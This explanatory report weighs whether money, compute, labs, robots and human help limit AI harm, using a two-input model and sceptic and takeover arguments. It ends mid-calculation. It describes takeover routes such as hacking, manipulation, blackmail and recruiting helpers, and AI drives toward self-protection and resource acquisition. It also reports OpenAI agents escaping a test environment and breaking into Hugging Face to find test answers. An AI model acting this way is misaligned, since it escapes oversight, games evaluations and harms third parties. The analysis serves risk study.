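# How far money, computing power, laboratories, robots and human help limit the harm AI can do

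## What it means for a resource to limit harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system produces text, code and commands to other software. Researchers disagree about how much damage these outputs could do at worst, and much of the disagreement is about things other than the system's intelligence. Some think a lack of money, laboratories, robots and human help limits the harm. Others expect a capable system to acquire these resources, or people to provide them.

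Suppose a language model can write a workable plan for blacking out a country's electricity grid for months. The model runs on a single computer with no network connection, has no bank account and controls no equipment. The only person who reads its output is a researcher who does not want to act on it. In this situation, the plan harms nobody, but the same plan would be dangerous if an embittered engineer at the grid operator read it.

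In this report, a *resource* is anything a harmful plan needs besides intelligence, such as money, computing power, materials, equipment, access rights or human labour. An *actuator* is anything that turns a system's output into a change in the world, such as a robot, a machine under software control, a bank transfer or a person who follows instructions. Many things are both, but a stock of poison is only a resource, because someone or something still has to carry it.

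AI safety researchers often use a related term, *affordances*. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines these as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, and says they determine which of its capabilities it can express in its current situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives internet access and the ability to run code as examples. It says that a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and that how close the system comes to that limit in a given setting depends partly on its affordances. The sealed computer above is the extreme case, because it leaves the system's capabilities intact but gives it no means of using them.

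The engineer's case differs from one in which the model carries out the plan by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis that offers no probabilities, distinguishes autonomous misalignment, in which a system acts on aims its developers never intended, from human misuse. It notes that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. The distinction matters for resources because an AI acting on its own starts with whatever its operators granted it, while a person using AI already has hands, a salary and perhaps a security pass, and may lack only the plan.

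### Worst case and expected case

The worst achievable harm is the damage that the most destructive feasible plan would do. Expected harm is the sum of every plan's damage multiplied by its probability of success. In an invented example, one plan would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and another would kill a thousand people and has an even chance. The worst achievable harm is a million deaths, and the expected harm is 1,500. A safeguard that halves the larger plan's chance of success lowers the expected harm to 1,000 deaths but does not change the worst case. A shortage that makes the larger plan impossible lowers the worst case to a thousand deaths and the expected harm to 500.

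A claim that a resource caps the harm AI can do is about the worst case. Much of the available evidence is about how often people fail because they lack skill or equipment. This evidence is more relevant to the expected case, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

### Binding constraints, caps and delays

A *binding constraint* is an input so scarce that adding more of any other input helps little. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* to ask what happens when intelligence, like the pilots, becomes plentiful. He imagines a system with no body that works through computers, existing robots and laboratory equipment, and instructions to people. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's dangers.

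Amodei guesses that a very intelligent system could be limited by the speed at which cells grow and people reply, missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, laws and social constraints, and the laws of physics. His essay is about benefits. The list changes when the subject is harm, because a harmful system would not respect the law and people's welfare as a well-behaved one would, though it would still have to deal with the police.

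Some of these limits are *delays*, which more intelligence can overcome with time, and others are *caps*, which it can't overcome at all. For example, scientists who need more data can build a bigger particle accelerator, and an intelligent enough AI could speed up construction, but no AI can send a signal faster than light. Amodei expects inputs other than intelligence to hold it back heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits later.

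Formal work on economic growth helps show how strong a claim it is to say that a resource caps harm. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on the limits of automation, studies bottleneck tasks. If output grows without end, either the amount of a bottleneck task that gets done or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without end. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and asks when human workers keep a place in the economy. If computing power is finite, a large but finite cost of automating a physical task can be enough to keep them there. If computing power grows without limit, the result depends on at least one essential physical task having an infinite automation cost, because a finite cost would only delay automation. Few tasks are obvious candidates for an infinite cost, so someone who claims that a resource caps harm has much more to prove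 than someone who claims that it slows harm down.

Delays can still help a great deal. If a plan needs two years of visible purchases, other people have two years to notice it. But this protection depends on somebody watching, unlike a limit set by physical law.

### A model with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to a whole economy, with physical work as one input and intelligence as the other. The same form serves for harm:

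H = (a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

H is the worst harm achievable, I is intelligence and R is resources. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input counts. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, and harm depends on whichever is smaller. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how much harm is possible, and when σ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other.

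The three cases below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. Both inputs have equal weight (a = ½), the units are arbitrary, and harm is 1 when I and R are both 1. Intelligence then rises from 1 to 100.

| Case | H at I = 1 | H at I = 10 | H at I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, R stays at 1 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| σ = 2, R stays at 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |
| σ = 0.5, R grows as √I | 1 | 4.81 | 18.2 | none |

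With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2IR/(I + R). If R stays at 1, harm is 2I/(I + 1), which approaches 2 as I grows but never reaches it. Raising intelligence from 1 to 100 therefore less than doubles the harm, and doubling it again to 200 adds only 0.01. If intelligence stays at 100 and resources double instead, H rises from 1.98 to 3.92, so resources are the binding constraint.

With σ = 2 the formula becomes ((√I + √R)/2)², so I = 100 and R = 1 give H = 5.5² = 30.25. If R is zero, H is still 25. This implies that the sealed computer, with no account, equipment or helper, would do most of the damage anyway, which hardly anyone believes. High substitutability is plausible only for a system that already has some outlet to the world, where better planning might let it manage with fewer resources.

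In the third case, intelligence replaces resources no better than in the first, but it lets the system acquire more of them. At I = 100 the system holds R = 10, so H = 2 × 100 × 10 / 110, or 18.2. For large I, harm grows roughly as 2√I, without limit. At I = 10 this system does slightly more harm than the one with σ = 2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that speeds up AI research. It uses elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent, multiplying them along each path from cause to effect and adding up the paths. The same method can show where the growth in harm comes from. In the third case, at I = 100, one per cent more intelligence raises harm by about 0.09 per cent directly and by about 0.45 per cent through the extra resources it brings, so about five sixths of the added harm comes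 through resources. The paper describes a similar loop in AI development, where higher economic output pays for more computing power and so may loosen the bottleneck.

### Can intelligence replace resources, or acquire them?

The table leaves open how large σ is and whether R grows with I. Most disagreements about caps are about one of these two questions.

Kording and Marinescu argue that more intelligence reduces waste in the use of effectors, physical things such as an arm or an excavator's shovel that change the world, but gains nothing once the waste is gone. That is a reason to put σ, the elasticity of substitution, below one. They say that nobody has measured σ directly, and they use 0.6, the middle of the range that other economists estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Their model covers output and wages and does not estimate harm.

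The exact value of σ matters, not only whether it is above or below one. In the formula above, with R at 1, σ = 0.6 puts the ceiling on harm at 2.8. With σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 512, and harm has reached only about 7.5 when intelligence is 100. A ceiling that high is not reassuring. The value of σ may also change over time, although the formula treats it as constant. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technical progress may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make it easier to substitute one input for the other.

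Slow growth in the total stock of physical resources does not by itself settle how hard they are to acquire. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of AI for a given task halves roughly every six months, while capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. Over a few years, it is therefore fair to treat R as roughly fixed for the economy as a whole. But a single AI system or criminal needs control of only some existing trucks, and does not have to wait for the world to build more.

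Greater intelligence may not bring such control. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, separates two claims that are often made together. The first is that a party with more overall control today will tend to hold a still larger share tomorrow. The second is that a more intelligent party will gain a larger share even against a rival who has more of everything else. Grace knows of no reason to expect the second. Money, allies, standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may start with none of them. The third case in the table assumes the second claim. If R did not respond to I, the third case would be the same as the first, with its ceiling of 2.

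However, the resources an AI system holds depend partly on other people's decisions, and people can be persuaded to change their minds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises anyone granting a system an affordance to allow for the chance that an advanced system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Neither argument is based on measurements, and the answer may well differ between resources such as money and laboratories.

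In the model, the same complementarity that holds back an AI acting alone also makes AI most dangerous when it is misused by those who already have resources. With σ still at 0.5, an organisation with resources of 100 and intelligence of 1, which is rich and well equipped but short of expertise, can do harm of 1.98 on its own. With an AI that raises I to 100, it can do harm of 100. The same help raises the harm that someone with resources of 1 can do from 1 to only 1.98.

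### More than one route

So far H has stood for a single plan. A disaster can usually happen by several routes, which need different resources. A weapon needs materials and a laboratory, while an attack on a power grid may need little beyond access to its software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk on that route, but that the total risk can't be judged without examining the alternatives.

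In the model, each route has its own σ, R and ceiling, and the worst achievable harm is the highest ceiling among them. If one route has a ceiling of 2 and another a ceiling of 50, the worst achievable harm is 50, and lowering the first ceiling to 1 does not change that. If a third route has no ceiling, the worst achievable harm has none either. Expected harm is a sum over routes, so closing any route removes its share, but only to the extent that attackers do not move to a route that remains open.

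A plan fails if any step on its route fails, but any route can replace another. Someone arguing that AI could cause a given disaster therefore has to show that every step on one route is possible, while someone arguing that a shortage rules the disaster out has to show that it blocks every route, including any that nobody has thought of yet. The second argument is easier to make when all the known routes need the same resource. If the weapon and the attack on the grid both needed a large sum of money, a limit on money would constrain both, whereas a limit on laboratory equipment would not protect the grid.

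## The case that intelligence alone cannot do the worst damage

Sceptics of AI catastrophe usually make general claims about how intelligence turns into power and how anyone learns to control the physical world, rather than examining each route to disaster. If those claims are right, they apply to every route.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is one of the most widely discussed versions of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with important but "normal" technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than seeing it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

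Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is its ability to change its environment. They think power is what matters for AI's effects on the world, and that more capability does not automatically bring more power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish sees this as their central disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Those people treat a more capable system as almost bound to become more powerful, so they concentrate on how to keep control of it.

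History gives some support to the distinction between intelligence and power. People had brains much like today's for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or smelted metal. Their power over their surroundings grew because they accumulated tools, writing and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and not because of human biology.

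On this view, if a new model improves a rogue system's planning, people can use a similar model to improve their own. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI acting alone and people who use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

This holds only while the people contribute something. A person who overrules a modern chess program usually makes its play worse, so the two together are no stronger than the program alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outplays people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. One task they consider different is forecasting political events such as elections. Much of the error in these forecasts comes from things that nobody could foresee with the available data, so they expect a trained team with simple software to forecast nearly as well as any AI could. They also expect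 such teams to nearly match AI at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, replied that evolution never selected people for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were not talking about brains. Better polling, training and software all improve human forecasts, so the limit moves. This answers Alexander's biological point, but it doesn't establish that human teams are already near the limit. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that questions whether a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, also finds it a little suspicious to assume that humans happen to be near the top.

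An AI system can use tools such as a search engine, a compiler or a bank's website, often faster than a person can. It cannot use some others because it lacks a password, a licence, a contract or a pair of hands. The argument that a lack of tools limits the harm AI can do is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking that an AI would not get access to them.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work with someone. It considers games such as Go and Diplomacy misleading guides to power because they reward strategic reasoning in isolation. Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and the essay argues that this kind of skill has little to do with power. It grants that AI can seek power, and that a digital mind could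 have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has, but it disputes that current training produces them.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in *Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity?*, a 2014 article for the news site Vox. He wrote that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power, that machines depend heavily on people, and that real intelligence takes a great deal of practical experience. Human leaders depend on followers for much of their power. A ruler with a large army can still lose access to foreign bank accounts, and an AI that relied on payments or threats would face the same risk with less loyal followers. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him. These are good reasons to expect that an AI would have difficulty ruling, but a system or a criminal that only wants to destroy something needs far fewer followers, and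 for less time.

### Limits outside the system

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so a system can't remove them by improving its own technical design.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the idea that AI could do the research that produces better AI, which would then do the next round of research faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would not lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design does not remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying it. A system that became a hundred times better at reasoning after many such rounds would still need a bank to open an account, a factory to make parts and a regulator to approve a product. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology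 despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. Cleverer engineers would not fix this, because the problem is not a lack of clever engineering.

The words "and should be" make the thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, as the paper states plainly. A limit that people have to maintain protects them only while they maintain it. A bank's identity check, for example, stops an AI from opening an account only while the bank enforces it. These limits therefore seem to delay harm more than cap it.

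An AI can't acquire a factory by rewriting its own code, but better code might make it better at earning money, finding stolen passwords or writing convincing letters. If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is right, it would limit what the AI could gain through the letters, but not through theft or ordinary purchases from sellers who have no reason to refuse.

Despite its confident central claim, the guide acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. It is hard to see why self-improvement would make a difference if it could not affect any of the important limits. The admission makes most sense if some of those limits are partly technical, or if a much better system could get around them.

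Narayanan still makes this exception in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a post on his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference. He calls the framework correct and useful unless some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had said in the 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In 2026 he said that people should take it seriously, but denied that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

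The newest evidence from AI as Normal Technology on this subject is about research ability. In August 2026 it published an essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the "yet" in the essay's title leaves open that agents will improve. Poor research judgement is also a limit within the AI system itself, so better technical design could remove it.

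### Thinking and experiment

Other sceptics start from science and engineering. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking will solve problems by itself. He argues that an intelligence cannot produce results without running experiments, building prototypes and failing. His example is a cure for death. Even a very intelligent system would need many generations of experiments on living organisms, and then on people, and more thinking would not make the subjects age faster.

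Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will soon arrive, including that intelligence can grow without limit and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He said that no evidence supported any of the five, although they might turn out to be true.

Kelly is writing about useful discoveries, and causing harm may take less testing. A treatment for ageing has to keep people healthy for decades without side effects, while a weapon doesn't have to be safe. But it does have to work, and an attacker who expects only one attempt has a strong reason to test it first. Kelly's argument therefore applies to weapons nobody has built before, but less well to copies of weapons whose effects are already known.

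Computing power sometimes does replace experience, as it did in the game of Go. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to beat the best earlier programs by playing against itself for a few days at most. It could produce its own data this way because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a computer can work out who has won. A biologist can't do the same, and has to test real cells to learn how they behave.

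AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Finding that shape used to take long laboratory work. AlphaFold shows that intelligence can get far more out of old experiments than people expected, which is a real problem for the claim that every new result needs a new experiment. But it learned to make these predictions from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

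A physicist who writes as titotal explains in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023) why simulation can't simply take the place of measurement. The equations that govern atoms and electrons are known, so in principle a computer could predict how any material behaves. The trouble is the size of the calculation. An exact description of a group of electrons needs a number for every arrangement that all of them could be in together. Suppose a simple grid has 10 points in each of three dimensions, which gives each electron 1,000 possible positions. The description then needs 1,000ᴺ numbers for N electrons:

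| Electrons | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ |
| 10 (one water molecule) | 10³⁰ |
| 27 | 10⁸¹ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store the last description, however intelligent its user. Physicists therefore use approximations that are quick to calculate but sometimes wrong. The *band gap* in titotal's title is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current through a material. Common approximations get it badly wrong for many materials, and physicists discover the errors by measuring it. Titotal argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, would face the same problem.

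The calculation rules out brute force, but a more intelligent system might still find better approximations. Engineers design bridges and vaccines without solving these equations exactly. We can still conclude that a designer working from simulation alone will make errors it can't detect, and that it will make more of them as the design moves further from anything already measured.

Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Rethinking AI* without arguing from physics. She holds that mastery of the physical world has to come through interaction with it. She doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work the first time, and she says that a language model trained only on public or purchased data will not invent molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. She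 also makes the testable prediction that no drug will enter clinical trials without some kind of laboratory experiment before the animal tests.

Constantin's claim covers only an AI that learns from records. It leaves open what an AI could do if it could order experiments, read the results and try again. She has also withdrawn much of her earlier optimism. In a 2023 post she doubted that current methods were on the way to real intelligence, and she thought AI-trained robots made too little business sense to attract serious money. She now expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later, and robots did attract serious money. She concludes that difficulty and expense do not permanently block something lucrative unless someone prohibits it by force. She still thinks an inventor needs contact with the world, but on her new view of markets, companies are much more likely to give AI that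 contact.

### The missing steps in takeover stories

These arguments challenge stories about how an AI could take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, gave a famous one in *AGI Ruin*. In it, an AI gets onto the internet and orders custom proteins from companies that make them. It bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine the proteins into a tiny factory. The factory builds a better one, which makes microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment.

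Critics ask about the steps this scenario leaves out. Nobody knows how to design the tiny factory, and the previous arguments suggest that the AI would need experiments to find out. Experiments need equipment, materials and people with practical skill, and most prototypes fail. The AI would also have to keep the whole project secret while buying unusual goods and hiring specialists. In a second essay, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), titotal looked into the research on building diamond structures atom by atom and found a small field with few working experiments.

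Critics of takeover stories infer from ordinary engineering projects that an AI would need years to produce a new kind of weapon, however well it could plan. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and it takes years to get from a chip's design to its manufacture.

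The comparison is imperfect because none of these projects ran as fast as was physically possible. Governments argued over budgets and changed requirements, and fighters had to be designed to keep their pilots alive. More thinking would remove some of the delay. Military projects are also a poor guide to the smallest harmful project, which might need only one room and a few people.

Yudkowsky calls his story a lower bound, meaning that a system smarter than he is would find something at least as good, so refuting the story does not refute his broader claim. But this reply requires critics to accept that a route exists when nobody can describe one whose steps all work. Critics are right to ask for such a description from people who claim that a specific disaster is possible. Their objection does not show that no route exists, and it is weaker against routes that use only existing technology.

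### The argument, premise by premise

The sceptics' varied claims combine into one argument with four premises. Two are about *substitution* (whether intelligence can replace other resources), one is about *acquisition* (whether it can obtain them) and one is about *speed*.

1. **Substitution.** The worst disasters take equipment, materials or other people's cooperation, and beyond some point more intelligence can't make up for a lack of them. Kelly, Constantin and titotal hold this about the physical world, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold a related view when they separate capability from power.
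2. **Substitution.** Nobody can work out a radically new weapon from existing records and simulation. It takes new experiments. Titotal and Constantin hold this most explicitly, and it follows from Kelly's attack on thinkism.
3. **Acquisition.** A system does not obtain the missing resources just by becoming more intelligent, because people and institutions control them and can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this, and so did Lee in 2014. Constantin's argument does not rely on it.
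4. **Speed.** Even with access, it takes years to run experiments, build things and put them to use, and other people can respond in that time. Kelly holds this about discovery, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold it about AI's effects in general.

**Conclusion.** An AI cannot do the worst damage through intelligence alone, and if it ever gains the other means it needs, it will gain them slowly enough for people to act.

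In the two-input formula, the premises about substitution mean that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one. The premise about acquisition means that resources do not rise with intelligence, and the premise about speed means that they rise slowly, if at all. The conclusion follows if all these premises are true, but some are stronger than others.

The substitution premises have the best support, but they only show that a plan needs resources. Without the acquisition premise, they don't limit the harm an AI can do. An AI that can pay a laboratory to run experiments, for example, has the contact with the physical world that the sceptics say it needs. Yet the sceptics offer the least evidence for the acquisition premise. Lee's argument about relationships is plausible, as is the argument that a bank can refuse an account, but nobody cited here measures how often refusal happens. Grace's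 doubt that a smarter party gains on a richer one also supports the premise, but it isn't based on measurement either.

The claim that new weapons need new experiments does not apply to old ones. Someone who copies a known weapon, or attacks software with known weaknesses, may need skill and materials but no new science. Much of the argument also does not apply to people who use AI and already have a laboratory, money or colleagues.

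### Does slow adoption imply a low ceiling on harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed evidence is about the speed of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, made for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a method such as a language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, individuals start to use the product, and society then adapts to it.

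The 2025 guide gives figures for how slow the later stages can be. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. These numbers are now old, but they illustrate the guide's distinction between having access to a capability and using it.

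In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan comes close to concluding that harm from AI will be slow and limited. He says that many bottlenecks separate AI's capabilities from its effects, "both good and bad". But he adds that this is especially true for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful from it, which suggests that the bottlenecks on the bad effects may be weaker.

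Adoption figures describe what most people do, while the worst deliberate harm depends on what the most dangerous user does. If half a per cent of a chatbot's 200 million users use its best model, a million people are using that model. This is slow adoption for the economy, but more than enough for an attack that needs one skilled and determined person.

Many of the barriers also hold back only people who follow rules. According to the guide, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation will keep doctors from handing their decisions to ChatGPT. These do not restrain a poisoner, who has no licence to lose. Companies must also retrain staff, reorganise departments and make a tool reliable enough for customers, whereas a fraudster can send a million messages and tolerate a failure rate of 99.9 per cent. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology book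 publisher, Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on these "risks of scale", in which AI does things at volumes and speeds that were previously impossible.

Slow adoption may even increase the damage, because defenders have to adopt technology too. If a hospital takes three years to approve an AI tool that finds weaknesses in its network, and a criminal gang starts using a similar tool in a week, the gang has the advantage for most of those three years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the two authors, warns against slowing defences while adversaries speed up attacks. It also disputes their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects are gradual, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

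Criminals also need materials and practical skill, and secrecy makes learning harder because they can't advertise for experts or publish their failures and ask for advice. These are the barriers that Kelly, titotal and Constantin describe. They come from chemistry, biology and the difficulty of skilled work, and would exist even if every business adopted AI tomorrow, so figures about ChatGPT's users don't measure how high they are.

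Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI systems under control even without giving them the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. Their case for safety does not depend on slow diffusion. In the guide they say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can accept one without the other.

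The guide does, however, apply one part of the diffusion argument to safety. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. An incident in July 2026 counts against this. During a test, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk describes how the agents coordinated while they searched the internet for answers to the test. Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, still thinks AI is about as unlikely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land.

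The incident does not refute Kaplan, since breaking into a company's computers falls far short of killing everyone. But the agents did their damage during testing, before any of the slow stages of adoption had begun, and the external limit meant to contain them was software.

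## The case that a capable AI would get what it lacks

The sceptics' argument assumes that an AI does not obtain resources merely by becoming more capable. Most people who expect an AI catastrophe reject this assumption. They accept that a takeover needs money, equipment and helpers, but they think a capable system would obtain them, much as a company founder with a good idea and no capital does. They claim that almost any AI with goals would try to acquire resources, and that a capable one would succeed.

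### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that giving an AI system harmless goals does not make it harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep others from changing their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

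Whatever the goal, more money, computing power or helpers usually make success more likely. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that turns the Earth into computers to search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers now call it *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

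The argument has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. The argument also matters little for many small, ordinary tasks. A system that has to book a train ticket gains almost nothing from a second data centre, and trying to get one would take time and attract attention. We should therefore expect an AI to seek more resources only when the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

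Until recently there was little sign of AIs trying to get more resources. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from July 2025, he said researchers were looking for this behavior and not finding much of it. He said nobody had seen a model try to set up a copy of itself that people couldn't shut down, or move money into its own bank account. He thought the models were too unreliable for this, and that training on short tasks gave them little reason to learn it. He expected the risk to grow if companies trained models on open-ended instructions, such as to make money by any means.

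A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. They took access nobody had granted them for a goal unrelated to power, which is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts. But they were looking for information for one task, not a lasting stock of resources.

All of this is about AI acting on its own. When a person uses AI to do harm, the person supplies the motive, so only the claim about means matters.

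### What each skill could obtain

Bostrom's book has a list of abilities, which he called cognitive superpowers, that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives six:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
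| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money |

These skills can partly stand in for one another. *Superintelligence 8* points out that hacking or economic productivity could bring in a lot of money, and that money and human-level social skill might be enough to recruit AI researchers, who could then improve the system. An AI short of one resource could therefore use another to get it. In the two-input formula, this is the case in which R grows with I and harm has no ceiling.

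Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only in relation to other agents' abilities. An AI that is excellent at hacking has no superpower if the banks it attacks have equally good AI looking for the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that people can use similar models is therefore a strong one here, as long as the defenders use them.

The list also defines each skill by what it obtains, which assumes part of the conclusion. A good enough hacker could steal money if there is money within reach and some way to keep it. But how much is within reach and how long a thief could keep it depend on banks and police, which a list of skills doesn't cover.

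### One outlet to the world

In Yudkowsky's story, an AI orders proteins over the internet and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to combine them. The last section covered the scientific objections. The story matters to the dispute about resources because the AI starts with only an internet connection and a way to pay or persuade people, and it needs just one person to follow its instructions.

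Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same claim more generally in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people for help, and could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. They think a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", and no robots.

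Their examples are real, but the people involved did only easy things. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, although the model had made no attempt to organise them. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Doing secret laboratory work for a stranger is a much bigger commitment than complaining to a company or spending an evening at a parade.

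Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But those bosses built their organisations and their reputation for violence before they were arrested. A new AI system is more like an unknown prisoner who writes letters to strangers. Money would help it a good deal, and so would sending a large number of messages.

Those who make this case add that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so a capable AI could take control of them. Recent demonstrations described in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) suggest that newer language models are getting closer to controlling general-purpose robots competently. It is a separate question whether there are enough robots and whether they can do the necessary work.

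Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who picture an AI stuck in a box lack imagination. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a system without a body can't affect anything, but it leaves open how often people would agree to assist an AI, whether they would be any good at the work, and whether they would keep quiet.

### Three hundred million copies

Yudkowsky's story needs an AI that can design things no person can. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, assumes only that AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He argues that the danger comes from the number of copies. He sets aside why AIs would turn against people and asks what would happen if they cooperated to do it. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

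In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says that people can make the whole case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. This avoids a long-running argument about how much extra intelligence would help. Someone who thinks human teams are already near the limit at forecasting or persuasion could still worry about AIs outnumbering people.

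The calculation starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Engineers count computing work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The Cold Takes post assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

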